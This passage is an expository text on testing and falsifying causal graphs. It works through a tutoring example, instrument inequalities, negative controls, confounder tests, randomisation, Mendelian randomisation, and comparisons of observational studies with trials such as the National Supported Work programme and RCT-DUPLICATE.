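If even one of these independences fails in the population, the graph is false. In *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019) prefer such local tests to a single score for overall fit, because a local test shows where the graph is wrong. If B and C are still associated when A is fixed, the analyst can look for an arrow between them or for a second common cause.

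A complete graph has no missing arrows, so it offers no such checks. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a graph in which Z affects X and Y, and X affects Y. The graph makes substantial assumptions: Y affects neither X nor Z, X does not affect Z, and nothing except Z affects both X and Y. Data on the three variables can neither refute nor corroborate any of these. The same graph justifies the simplest adjustment for a confounder, so an analyst who adjusts for one measured variable cannot use data on just those three variables to check whether the adjustment was enough.

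Testing for a missing arrow also requires holding the right variables fixed. Shi, Zhou and Li (2021), in *Testing Directed Acyclic Graph via Structural, Supervised and Generative Adversarial Learning*, warn against fixing all the others, because fixing a collider can make an absent arrow seem present. Their test of a single arrow does not fix any variable that the supposed effect influences. To identify those variables, they estimate a causal order from the data. This estimate assumes that noise is additive and that the distribution determines the graph, so their test of one arrow relies on assumptions about many others.

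### A chain with numbers

Suppose a school has recorded each pupil's hours of tutoring (X), score on a quiz that measures knowledge (Z) and exam mark (Y). A teacher believes that tutoring improves marks only by improving knowledge:

tutoring → knowledge → exam mark

Suppose all effects are linear, the correlation between tutoring and knowledge is 0.6, and the correlation between knowledge and marks is 0.5. By Wright's rule, the chain tutoring → knowledge → marks predicts a correlation between tutoring and marks of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The chain has two coefficients and there are three correlations, so one correlation is left to check the chain against. A complete graph would have three coefficients, which would leave no correlation for a check.

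Suppose the observed correlation is 0.45. The partial correlation measures how strongly tutoring and marks are related once knowledge is fixed:

(0.45 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.22

If the chain is true, this partial correlation should be zero apart from sampling error. The standard test, Fisher's z-test, gives z ≈ 4.4 with 400 pupils, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. With 50 pupils, the same partial correlation gives z ≈ 1.5, so the teacher would have no reason to reject the chain.

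With 400 pupils the chain is in trouble, but the test does not show what is wrong with it. Each of these explanations reproduces all three correlations exactly:

| Explanation | Effect of knowledge on marks |
|---|---|
| Tutors also teach exam technique | 0.36 |
| Richer families buy tutoring and help in other ways | 0.36 |
| Anxious pupils learn more but do worse in exams | 0.75 |
| The chain is true, but a third of the variation in quiz scores is noise | 0.61 |

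The teacher's graph in the last row is correct but still fails, because pupils with the same quiz score do not all have the same knowledge.

Now suppose the observed correlation is 0.30. The chain is consistent with this, but so is its reversal, in which marks affect knowledge and knowledge affects tutoring. So is the fork, in which pupils who know more seek out more tutoring and also get better marks. The three graphs are Markov equivalent, so they would fit the data equally well however many pupils were observed. The teacher can rule out the reversal if the tutoring came before the exam. To rule out the fork, in which tutoring has no effect on marks, the teacher would need a record of what the pupils knew before the tutoring began.

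### Instruments

When a treatment and its outcome have a hidden common cause, researchers often look for an instrument. This is a variable that affects the treatment, has no effect on the outcome except through the treatment, and shares no hidden cause with the outcome. A lottery that offers patients a drug may qualify:

```
lottery ──→ drug ──→ recovery
             ↑          ↑
             └─ hidden ─┘
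```

This graph implies no independences among the three observed variables, and economists long thought that nobody could test it. Pearl (2013), in *On the Testability of Causal Models with Latent and Instrumental Variables*, a paper that dates from 1995, showed that it does imply an inequality. To see why, divide the patients into those who would recover without the drug and those who would not. The lottery makes the two groups equally common among winners and losers. If winning affects recovery only through the drug, every loser who goes untreated and stays ill belongs to the group that would not recover. Every winner who goes untreated and recovers belongs to the other group. The two shares therefore cannot add up to more than one:

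P(untreated and ill | lost) + P(untreated and recovered | won) ≤ 1

If 70% of losers are untreated and ill, and 40% of winners are untreated and recover, the two percentages add up to 110%. The graph allows at most 100%, so it is false. Three similar inequalities cover the other combinations.

Researchers need to know how the study was run to tell which assumption a violation refutes. If they are sure that the lottery was random, winning must have affected recovery other than through the treatment, for instance psychologically. If a placebo rules that out, Pearl would blame selection bias, in which winners and losers differed from the start. Researchers can use stricter inequalities if they assume that no patient would do the opposite of what the lottery suggests, but then a violation might only mean that some patients would.

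Passing the test is much weaker evidence for the graph than failing is against it. If every winner takes the drug and no loser does, the inequalities always hold, even if winning itself cures patients by improving their mood. According to *Graphical methods for inequality constraints in marginalized DAGs* (2012), when all three variables have two values, any data that satisfy the inequality could have come from a valid instrument. With a three-valued instrument, some data satisfy the inequality even though no valid instrument could have produced them. If the treatment is continuous, such as a dose, the graph places no constraint on the data. Other constraints, based on entropy, apply however many values the variables have, though *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (2014) describes these too as necessary but not sufficient.

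A second instrument allows another check. In the earlier lottery example, the offer raised the share treated by 50 percentage points and the share who recovered by 10, so the effect was 20 points if the treatment helps everyone equally. Suppose the researchers also send reminder letters to a random half of the patients. The letters raise the share treated by 30 points and the share who recover by 12, which implies an effect of 40 points. Economists call the comparison of these two estimates an overidentification test, because there is more than one estimate of the same effect.

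The disagreement shows that the two instruments can't both be valid if everyone benefits equally. The lottery or the letters may affect recovery by another route, or the letters may have reached patients who benefit more. If the letters had raised recovery by 6 points, both estimates would have been 20 and would have passed the test. But both could still be wrong in the same way. If offers and letters also prompt check-ups, and check-ups account for half of each gain, the true effect is 10 points.

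Huber and Kueck (2022) devised a test that needs only one possible instrument and does not assume that it is valid. If the instrument is valid and the treatment has no hidden common cause with the outcome, the instrument and the outcome are independent among people with the same treatment and the same recorded characteristics. If there is a hidden common cause, the treatment is a collider, and holding it fixed links the instrument to the outcome. Huber and Kueck also proved the converse, that independence implies a valid instrument and no hidden confounding, provided that the instrument is associated with the treatment, no effects run backwards and faithfulness holds, meaning that no influences cancel out. A pass would therefore be unusually informative, but only for someone willing to assume faithfulness.

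They applied the test to American census data on whether having more children reduces mothers' paid work. Parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child, and the sexes of the first two children are close to random. The test mostly rejected independence. Either hidden factors affect both family size and work, or the children's sexes are not a valid instrument, or both.

### Traces of hidden variables

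Some missing arrows imply neither an independence nor an inequality, but an equation. Consider a lottery for places on a course that prepares people for an exam. Anyone may take the exam, and passing it helps people find a job. Nobody has recorded motivation, which affects both attendance and jobs:

```
lottery ──→ course ──→ exam ──→ job
              ↑                  ↑
              └─── motivation ───┘
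```

The graph has no arrow from the lottery to the job. This does not make the two independent, even with the course or the exam held fixed, because that opens the path through motivation. But suppose half the people are motivated. Lottery winners attend the course if they are motivated, and losers cannot attend. Among people who pass the exam, 80% of the motivated and 40% of the unmotivated find a job. The records then show these job rates among people who passed:

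| | Attended | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 80% | 40% |
| Losers | – | 60% |

Half of all winners attended, so the average for winners, weighted by attendance, is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%, the same as for losers. This is no accident of the numbers. With a for the lottery, b for the course, c for the exam and d for the job, the graph requires that

Σ_b P(b | a) · P(d | a, b, c) is the same for every a

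If the average for winners were 70%, the graph would be false. For example, employers might favour lottery winners, or motivation might also affect the exam. Pearl notes that he and Thomas Verma had already found two graphs that imply the same independences but different constraints of this kind. Even if the equation holds, the lottery may still affect jobs directly if another error in the graph offsets that effect.

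Negative controls are a way to look for hidden confounders without algebra. The researcher repeats the analysis with an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, or with a treatment that cannot affect the outcome. Suppose vaccinated pensioners are less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated ones, even after adjustment for recorded illnesses. If they are also less likely to die in summer, when hardly any flu is circulating, they were probably healthier to begin with.

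The placebo group in the clofibrate trial was a negative control of the other type. The death rate was lower among patients who reliably took their placebo than among those who did not. Since a placebo has no active ingredient, this difference refuted the assumption that the two groups were otherwise alike.

An association between a treatment and a control outcome refutes the graph only if the treatment doesn't affect that outcome. A flu vaccine, for example, might reduce summer deaths if some of them result from damage that flu did in winter. A control can also detect only the confounders it shares with the main analysis, so finding no association doesn't rule out others. If frail pensioners avoid vaccination and frailty affects the risk of death only when flu is circulating, summer deaths will show no association with vaccination, but the estimate for winter will be badly wrong.

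### Testing a whole graph

A large graph can imply hundreds of independences, and some will fail in any real data set. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023), Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues counted the failures for three graphs that researchers treat as correct. With tests at the 5% level, about 5% of true independences should fail by chance. The tests rejected 8% of the implied independences for signalling proteins in human immune cells, 22% for delays in a cloud-computing application and 50% for the fuel consumption of cars. The graphs may be partly wrong, but the tests are also unreliable, because no general test of conditional independence keeps its false-alarm rate at the chosen level for every distribution.

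One solution is to compare the graph with shuffled versions of itself. This test keeps the arrows in place, reassigns the variable names at random and counts the failures again. If at most 5% of the shuffled graphs do as well as the original, the original is significantly better than random. All three standard graphs passed, including the one with 50% failures.

Eulig and colleagues acknowledge that this is a low bar, but many graphs fail to clear it. On the protein data, two well-known discovery algorithms produced graphs that were not significantly better than random. Eulig and colleagues call a graph "falsified" if they cannot show that it beats random shuffling, so a true graph can be "falsified" because there are too few data. In their simulations, this tended to happen to small graphs with only ten observations.

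Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026), in *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, test the more demanding hypothesis that the graph is true, and they can do so with a single unusual event. Their principle is that weak outliers rarely cause strong ones. Suppose a web service is slower than it has been in all but one in a million measurements, and its only supposed cause is at a level that occurs once in a thousand. If the service was responding to that cause in its usual way, the probability of such an extreme delay is typically at most

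(1/1,000,000) / (1/1,000) = 1/1,000

So either the fault began in the service itself or the graph has the wrong cause. The test adds up such discrepancies across all the variables where the fault did not begin.

Orchard and colleagues tried this on a cloud application whose engineers have a map showing which service calls which. A slow service delays the services that call it, so engineers often reverse the map's arrows and treat the result as a causal graph. This graph did better than random in the shuffling test. The outlier test rejected it more often than chance would explain, and for almost every fault when traffic was heavy. Both results can be correct because a graph can be largely right and still be false. On data from a laboratory device with a trusted causal graph, the outlier test rejected that graph no more often than its significance level allows.

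The test assumes that the graph has no hidden common causes, and that the investigator knows where the fault began or at least how many variables it could have begun in. The simpler version, which uses each variable's outlier score separately, also assumes that no two variables are connected by more than one path. The power guarantees cover only certain errors. For example, the test can detect when the graph gives a variable affected by the fault a cause that the fault never reached. Errors in parts of the graph that the fault did not reach may go unnoticed.

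### Testing for hidden confounders

Most observational studies depend above all on there being no hidden common cause of treatment and outcome. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, look for such a cause by comparing many hospitals, schools or regions. They assume that how doctors choose treatments and how patients respond vary independently across hospitals. For each hospital, they fit one regression for the treatment and another for the outcome, then check whether the two sets of coefficients are related across hospitals.

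A hidden confounder can create such a relation. If doctors in some hospitals pay more attention to a sign of severity that nobody records, this changes both who gets treated and how much the outcomes of treated and untreated patients appear to differ. Karlsson and Krijthe proved that, in a linear model with normally distributed noise, the coefficients are dependent exactly when there is a hidden confounder, as long as treatment policy or the confounder's distribution varies between hospitals.

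They tested the method on records of American twin births from 1989 to 1991, with the state of birth in place of the hospital. They simulated the treatment and outcome so that they knew all five confounders. The method detected hidden confounders more often than two earlier methods did, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time when none were hidden. But in other simulations, false alarms became more frequent when the regressions had the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship.

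The assumption of independent mechanisms can also fail without any confounding within hospitals. For example, a hospital with excellent surgeons may operate more often and get better results from each operation. Karlsson and Krijthe say that a rejection counts against the whole set of assumptions. A pass does not show that the assumptions hold, although they suggest considering them to hold after one. In their own simulations, the test detected fewer confounders as the regressions became more flexible.

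*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect hidden confounders without data from multiple hospitals. The method fits a flexible regression of the outcome on the treatment and recorded characteristics, then fits it again with more weight on extreme cases. According to the paper's theorem, with unlimited data, the two regressions agree if and only if there is no hidden confounder.

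The test cannot detect confounders in general, because weighting cases by their treatment and characteristics does not change the average outcome among cases that share the same values of both. Regressions flexible enough to find that average will agree whether or not a confounder exists. The test can therefore work only if the permitted curves include the true effect but exclude the distorted curve that a confounder produces. If the regressions disagree, the permitted curves do not fit, which could be due to a confounder or a poor choice of curves.

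### Refutable but never confirmable

In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) explain the difference between refuting and confirming with the example of researchers who compare hospital records to learn about biology. If patients who look alike in the records have the same outcomes everywhere, the researchers may conclude that the same biological mechanism is at work everywhere.

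In their invented example, a computer flags patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. At both hospitals the flag is right for 90% of patients, whether or not they have sepsis. Also at both, 80% of patients with sepsis die, compared with 20% of the others. The hospitals differ only in how many of their patients have sepsis:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 30% | 70% |
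| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 79.4% | 95.5% |
| Deaths among flagged patients | 67.6% | 77.3% |

The death rate among flagged patients is 9.6 percentage points higher at hospital 2, although the biology is identical. This is because the flag is imperfect and a larger share of flagged patients there have sepsis.

Shahin and colleagues then build a second model in which the flag is always right and the hospitals give different care. Patients with sepsis die at a rate of 67.6% at hospital 1 and 77.3% at hospital 2. About 340 flagged patients per hospital give an 80% chance of detecting this gap. But both models imply the same distribution of hospital, flag and death, so no number of patients can show which model is right. Moving a patient with sepsis from hospital 1 to hospital 2 has no effect in the first model but raises the risk of death by 9.6 percentage points in the second.

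The claim that biology is the same everywhere can't be tested on its own, but it can be tested together with two other assumptions. One is that patients who look alike in the records have the same mix of true conditions at every hospital. The other is that neither the ordering of tests nor the computer's summary of the records affects the outcome directly. Together, the three imply that patients who look alike have the same outcomes at every hospital, so the 9.6-point gap shows that at least one of them is false. Finding no gap would not confirm them. For any such finding about a yes-or-no outcome that is never certain, Shahin and colleagues show how to build a model that gives the same result even though biology differs between hospitals, because the differences cancel out among patients who look alike.

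The same asymmetry applies to every missing arrow. Data can contradict the independence that a missing arrow implies, but any data that show the independence also fit a complete graph in which effects are zero or cancel out. Experiments can reduce the number of rival graphs, but they also often work by refutation. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) gives the example of a researcher whose graph implies that extra caffeine has no direct effect on students' grades once their course load is fixed. An experiment that finds such an effect falsifies the graph, and the researcher can repeat the procedure to look for other counterexamples.

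Researchers can confirm a graph if they add assumptions that they can support in other ways. In the sepsis example, a laboratory test that reveals every patient's true condition would show directly whether death rates differ among patients with sepsis. Even without such a test, the same-biology model fits the figures exactly only if the flag's error rate is 10% at both hospitals. A separate study that found a rate of 2% would count against the model.

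### What to blame for a failure

A failed prediction shows that at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but not which one. In the tutoring example, the problem could be a missing arrow, a hidden cause, a noisy quiz, the assumption that effects are linear, or the way pupils came to be in the records. Researchers usually need further data to tell which.

*Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) offers a way to distinguish between two common problems, a hidden confounder and a regression with the wrong shape. Researchers use observational data to estimate how a treatment effect varies between patients, then compare the estimate with a randomised trial. If the two disagree, they also check the estimate against observational data they had held out. In simulations, the estimate fitted the held-out data but not the trial when there was a hidden confounder,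 and fitted neither when the regression had the wrong shape.

A third possible explanation is that the treatment may work differently in the trial's patients. *Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (2026) describes a test across several sites that can reject either because the effects differ or because there is confounding. Comparing several randomised trials with one another first would help to tell these apart. If the effect is the same in all of them, differing effects become a less likely explanation for an observational study that disagrees.

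Another option is to ask the people who made the treatment decisions. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, propose showing doctors pairs of patients chosen by a matching procedure and asking why the treatment decisions differed. The doctors may be able to name a confounder that is missing from the records, whereas a statistical test can at best show that one is missing. The paper also reports strong evidence that records from intensive care units leave out confounders.

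### What a passed test is worth

Eulig and colleagues follow the philosopher Karl Popper in calling a graph that passes their test "corroborated (but not verified)". How much passing supports the graph depends on how likely the test was to detect an error. In the chain example, if the chain is true, it passes at the 5% level 95% of the time. If tutoring also affects marks directly and the true partial correlation is 0.22, the chain still passes about 68% of the time with 50 pupils, but less than 1% of the time with 400.

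Suppose the teacher initially considers the two possibilities equally likely. If the chain passes the test with 50 pupils, its probability rises from 50% to 58%. If it passes with 400, its probability rises to 99%. Passing a severe test can therefore strongly support a graph over a rival that predicted failure. It doesn't support the chain over the fork, which predicts the same result. If the teacher initially thought the fork and the chain equally likely, she should still think so after testing a million pupils.

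Repeated tests help for the same reason. Shahin and colleagues accept that a joint hypothesis gains support if it passes comparisons across many independent pairs of hospitals and many types of laboratory test. A rival explanation, that differences between hospitals happen to cancel, would require a new coincidence in each comparison. But if every hospital's records leave out the same confounder, the hypothesis may pass further comparisons only because of that omission.

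Data used to draw a graph cannot also support it. Eulig and colleagues note that when a discovery algorithm has used certain independences to draw a graph, only independences it did not use can count in the graph's favour. The same applies when an investigator repairs a graph after each failed test, as Hünermund and Bareinboim encourage. If the teacher adds an arrow from tutoring to marks because the correlation was 0.45, her new graph will fit perfectly, but only because it is complete and no correlations among those three variables could have contradicted it.

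## Evidence for an arrow from outside the data set

The teacher in the tutoring example could not tell the chain from the fork using the records of a million pupils, but she could by assigning tutors by lottery. In the fork, pupils who know more seek out more tutoring, and the tutoring has no effect. The lottery stops what pupils know from influencing who gets a tutor. If the tutored pupils still get better marks, by more than chance would explain, the fork is wrong.

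### What randomisation adds to a graph

Suppose that diligent pupils are more likely to find a tutor and also do better in exams. A lottery changes the graph as follows:

```
Pupils choose:

   ┌──── diligence ────┐
   ↓                   ↓
tutoring ────────→ exam mark

A lottery decides:

                 diligence ──┐
                             ↓
lottery ──→ tutoring ──→ exam mark
```

The draw alone determines who gets tutoring, so it removes the arrow from diligence to tutoring, and would also remove an arrow from family income, anxiety, or a cause that nobody has thought of. The teacher knows this part of the graph from how she ran the study and does not have to infer it from the marks. Cox and Wermuth (2004), in *Causality*, represent an intervention in the same way, as a missing link between the treatment and the background variables that would otherwise influence it. They credit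 the statistician Ronald Fisher with showing that randomisation supports conclusions about a treatment's effect without special assumptions about how uncontrolled factors vary.

A random draw removes the arrows into tutoring only if the teacher follows it. If a colleague moves struggling pupils into the tutored group, then struggling affects who gets tutored, and the graph needs an arrow into tutoring again. In a small trial, most of the diligent pupils may also land in one group by chance, but a confidence interval allows for that.

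### What a trial leaves open

A trial can show that tutoring affects exam results without showing how. Suppose it helps only by getting pupils to master the syllabus. Half the pupils are diligent and master it with or without a tutor, while the rest master it only with one. A pupil's chance of passing is 20%, plus 20 points for mastering the syllabus and 40 points for diligence. The pass rates are then:

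| | Tutored | Not tutored |
|---|---|---|
| All pupils | 60% | 50% |
| Pupils who mastered the syllabus | 60% | 80% |

Tutoring raises the pass rate by 10 points. But among pupils who mastered the syllabus, those without a tutor do better, because they are all diligent and only half of the tutored pupils are. An analyst who holds mastery fixed to look for a direct effect would wrongly conclude that tutoring harms pupils by some other route. The error arises because the lottery did not decide who mastered the syllabus, and mastery is a collider, affected by both tutoring and diligence.

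A trial that finds no average effect does not show that an arrow is missing, because a missing arrow means no direct effect on anyone. Cox and Wermuth mention a blood-thinning drug for stroke that could help some patients and kill others, depending on the kind of stroke. If the benefits and harms balanced, the average effect would be zero.

Randomisation also protects only the comparison between the groups it created. Patients in the clofibrate trial, the Coronary Drug Project, decided for themselves how reliably to take their pills, so a comparison of reliable with unreliable patients is observational, even inside a randomised trial. According to *The Enigma of Placebo Adherence and Health Outcomes*, three other heart trials later showed the same pattern as the clofibrate trial, with total mortality 46% to 76% lower among patients who took their pills more reliably.

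The National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme of the 1970s, randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to training or to a control group. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that many participants never completed the interviews that recorded their later earnings. If both training and job prospects influence who answers, then answering is a collider, and restricting the analysis to those who answered holds it fixed. The remaining groups may then no longer be comparable, even though random assignment made them so at the start.

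The trial's result may also not apply to people outside it. The programme had a large effect on women's earnings, a smaller and variable effect on former offenders' earnings, and almost none on young people's. Among the men, the estimate was $886 a year in one sample and $1,794 in a subset of it, perhaps because more of the men in the subset had been out of work for a long time. Someone who applies a trial's result to a new population therefore assumes that the factors that modify the effect are similar there. Krieger and Davey Smith (2017) argue more generally in *FACEing reality* that a study estimates an effect in its own setting, not a universal one.

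### Time order and mechanism

Many arrows involve variables that nobody can randomize, such as age, accidents or infections. For these arrows, the order of events is often the strongest evidence. In *Urinary tract infections in children*, specialists from several fields built a graph to support diagnosis. Many of its arrows were uncontroversial because they connected visible events that happened in a clear order.

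Knowing the order in which two variables occurred rules out an arrow from the later one to the earlier one. If the investigator in the oat example knew the order of all seven variables, she would only need to decide whether each of the 21 pairs has an arrow. That would cut the number of possible graphs from more than a billion to 2²¹, or about two million. Timing cannot reduce the number further, because it doesn't show that an earlier event influenced a later one or that the two had no common cause.

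The dates must also show when the events happened, not when they were recorded. Someone with undiagnosed lung cancer may feel ill and give up smoking, so their medical records show them quitting before the cancer appears, although the cancer came first. Job training raises a different problem, because people often enrol after a temporary drop in earnings, which labour economists call Ashenfelter's dip. Their earnings would have recovered anyway, so a rise after training is weak evidence that the training worked.

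Knowledge of a mechanism can support an arrow if it comes from separate research, like the laboratory work on HPV proteins. Cox and Wermuth distinguish explanations that researchers have merely proposed from those with solid evidence of their own. They also find an explanation more convincing if someone proposed it before seeing the data, since people can usually think of a plausible one afterwards.

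Inferring an effect in patients from a mechanism requires assuming that the mechanism operates at the doses people receive and that nothing offsets it. Clofibrate lowers cholesterol, which gave doctors a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the trial showed no reduction in deaths. A mechanism can also support leaving an arrow out, as the fumigant's short life did in the oat field. One working route is enough to justify an arrow, but leaving an arrow out requires ruling out every direct route from one variable to the other.

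### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, circumstances assign a treatment in a way that resembles a lottery. Such experiments are appealing, according to *Credible Causal Inference Beyond Toy Models* (Geraldo Bastías, 2024), because the investigator needs to understand only one source of variation in the treatment, not everything that influences the outcome. She still has to assume that this source is a valid instrument, and calling the study a natural experiment does not make this true. Geraldo Bastías recommends drawing a graph for each study because real studies seldom fit the standard designs exactly.

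Even a lottery can be an imperfect natural experiment. Imbens and Xu discuss a survey of lottery players in Massachusetts that measured how prize size affected later earnings from work. Winners of large and small prizes differed systematically before they won, probably because some had bought more tickets or were more willing to answer the survey. The researchers used records of earnings from the six years before the win to adjust for these differences. They also used the records to check the result, because a prize cannot affect earlier earnings. The checks supported the study's assumption that, after adjustment, prize size was unrelated to what people would have earned anyway.

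### Genetic variants as lotteries

Mendelian randomisation uses inheritance as a form of random assignment, because a parent passes on one of two copies of each gene at random. Epidemiologists use this randomness mainly to justify leaving arrows out of a causal graph.

A standard example concerns alcohol. Many people in East Asia carry a variant that slows the body's removal of acetaldehyde, a toxic product of alcohol. Drinking makes them flush and feel sick, so they tend to drink less. Researchers can use the variant as an instrument:

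```
variant ──→ drinking ──→ blood pressure
               ↑               ↑
               └─ way of life ─┘
```

Suppose carriers drink 20 fewer grams of alcohol a day than other people and their blood pressure is 4 units lower. If the graph is right and the effect is the same for everyone and proportional to the amount, each daily gram raises blood pressure by 4/20 = 0.2 units. The calculation does not require data on diet, exercise or income, even though these may influence both drinking and blood pressure.

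The graph leaves out an arrow between way of life and the variant. Inheritance justifies the omission within a family, but not necessarily across a population. If the variant is more common in a region where people also eat less salt, carriers will have lower blood pressure for that reason too. Parents who carry it may drink less and bring up their children differently. Comparing siblings avoids both problems but requires large samples.

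The missing arrow from the variant to blood pressure is harder to defend, because one gene can have several effects. Researchers can check it in places where few women drink, whatever their genes. If the variant works only through alcohol, it should be related to blood pressure among men but hardly at all among women. The same variant can be a poor instrument for studying another outcome, cancer of the oesophagus. Acetaldehyde, which can cause cancer, builds up in carriers who drink, so the variant could raise their risk of this cancer even while it lowers the amount they drink.

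Genetic differences also last a lifetime. A variant that slightly lowers blood pressure from birth may prevent more disease than a drug that lowers it by the same amount for five years, so a correct genetic estimate can be a poor prediction of a drug's effect.

### Agreement between methods with different weaknesses

Each kind of evidence depends on its own assumptions, so researchers often look for agreement between several kinds. Krieger and Davey Smith call this triangulation and recommend study designs with uncorrelated biases, in populations where exposures and confounders differ.

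Agreement between studies is stronger evidence when the studies could go wrong in different ways, as research on HDL cholesterol shows. People with more HDL have fewer heart attacks, but they may also exercise more, which could explain the difference. Genetic studies found little sign that raising HDL prevents heart attacks, and several drugs that raised it failed to prevent them in trials. A genetic study could go wrong because a variant has other effects, and a trial because a drug has side effects or patients take it too briefly. These separate faults are unlikely to hide a real benefit every time. Ten surveys that all failed to record exercise would be much weaker evidence, because they could all be wrong for the same reason.

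Cox and Wermuth repeat Fisher's advice for making observational studies more convincing: "Make your theories elaborate." They illustrate it with rubella. In 1941 an Australian doctor noticed that the mothers of several babies with the same eye malformation had been in early pregnancy during a rubella epidemic. Many later studies established that the malformation occurred only if the mother caught rubella in the first three months of pregnancy and had not been exposed to it before the pregnancy. A rival explanation, such as poor nutrition during the epidemic, would have to account for both conditions.

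### Job training and advertising

When a trial and an observational study address the same question, researchers can check whether the observational study's assumptions led to the right answer. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde did this with the National Supported Work programme. As Imbens and Xu recount, he kept the people who had received training, replaced the randomised controls with members of two national surveys, and applied the standard statistical adjustments of the time. The trial had shown that training raised annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men. The survey comparisons gave widely varying estimates, many large and negative.

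Before the training, men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, compared with $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other. In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba used only the survey members who resembled the trainees, and came close to the trial's estimate of $1,794 for the subset of men they studied. Imbens and Xu repeated the comparison with newer methods. Before adjustment, trainees in this subset earned $8,497 less than members of the first survey. After adjustment for ten characteristics, every method gave a positive estimate, and several came near $1,794.

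This result seems to support the assumed graph, in which those ten characteristics block every back-door path. Imbens and Xu also estimated the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The true effect was zero, but with the survey controls every method gave a large negative estimate. This may have happened because the test required leaving 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment, or because trainees differed in something unrecorded, such as perseverance.

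Other results suggest that the close match was partly luck. With the second survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Even with the first, the predictions for men with particular characteristics ranged from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102, compared with a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817 in the trial data. The errors for different kinds of men largely cancelled in the average.

Advertising provides a test on a much larger scale. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 randomised experiments on Facebook. To imitate a study without a control group, they took the users who were eligible for each campaign and compared those who saw the advertisements with those who did not. They could adjust for more than 5,000 features of each user. The table gives the median percentage by which the advertisements raised each outcome:

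| Outcome | Experiments | Machine-learning adjustment | Matching similar users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods greatly overestimated the effects. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook uses automated auctions to decide who sees an advertisement, based on constantly updated predictions of how each user will respond. It does not normally keep the details of each auction for later analysis. In a graph, those details would be common causes of seeing the advertisement and buying the product, so having thousands of other variables does not make up for missing them.

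### Emulating drug trials

The best-known comparison in medicine is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded partly by the US Food and Drug Administration. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes attempts to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials using three databases of American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers selected patients who met similar entry criteria and had just started one of the two treatments. They matched the groups on more than 100 characteristics and registered a protocol before comparing outcomes. They chose trials that seemed feasible to copy, so the sample does not represent drug trials in general.

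The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82 across the trials, and 66% of the database estimates fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. The correlation was 0.93 and the share was 88% for the 16 trials that the databases could copy most closely, compared with 0.53 and 50% for the other 16. The researchers grouped the trials this way afterwards, so the contrast is exploratory.

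Individual trials reveal more about confounding. In the table, a ratio of 1 means no difference between treatments, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug named first in the comparison:

| Trial | Type of drug | Database, unadjusted | Database, adjusted | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| SAVOR-TIMI | Diabetes | 0.65 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
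| ONTARGET | Blood pressure | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |

Adjustment removed most of the error for LEADER but only about half for SAVOR-TIMI and ONTARGET, and it increased the error for PARADIGM-HF. The researchers had expected trouble with SAVOR-TIMI because patients on an expensive new drug tend to be richer than those on a cheap old one, and insurance claims contain little information about wealth.

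Some disagreements arose because the trial and the database study measured different effects. In several trials of lung drugs, patients had to stop their usual medicine when they entered, which may have made some of them worse. Patients in ordinary care seldom do this when they start a new drug. In IMPACT, one of these trials, the ratio was 0.85, while in the database study it was 1.13. Both could be correct, because the trial combined the effect of starting a new drug with the effect of stopping an old one.

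Predicting the result of a trial that is still running is a harder test, since nobody can adjust the analysis to fit a known answer. Slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) compare such predictions with the results of six trials that have since reported. For SOUL, a diabetes trial, the prediction was 0.85 and the result 0.86, although the unadjusted figure was 0.54. For GRADE, another diabetes trial, the prediction of no difference (1.01) was wrong, as the trial found 0.79. For COBRRA-VTE, a trial of blood thinners, the prediction was 0.67 and the result 0.44, although the researchers thought they had copied the trial's design closely. In the other three trials, chance could explain the difference between prediction and result.

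A broader review found weaker agreement than the 2023 study. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covered 106 pairs of emulations and trials from 49 studies. The correlation between their estimates was 0.58, or 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation copied the trial most closely. On average, the observational ratio was 0.97 times that of the trial, but only 59% of the observational estimates were within 20% of the trial's. The reviewers note that the emulations were done after the trials were published and that only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol, so failed attempts may have gone unpublished.

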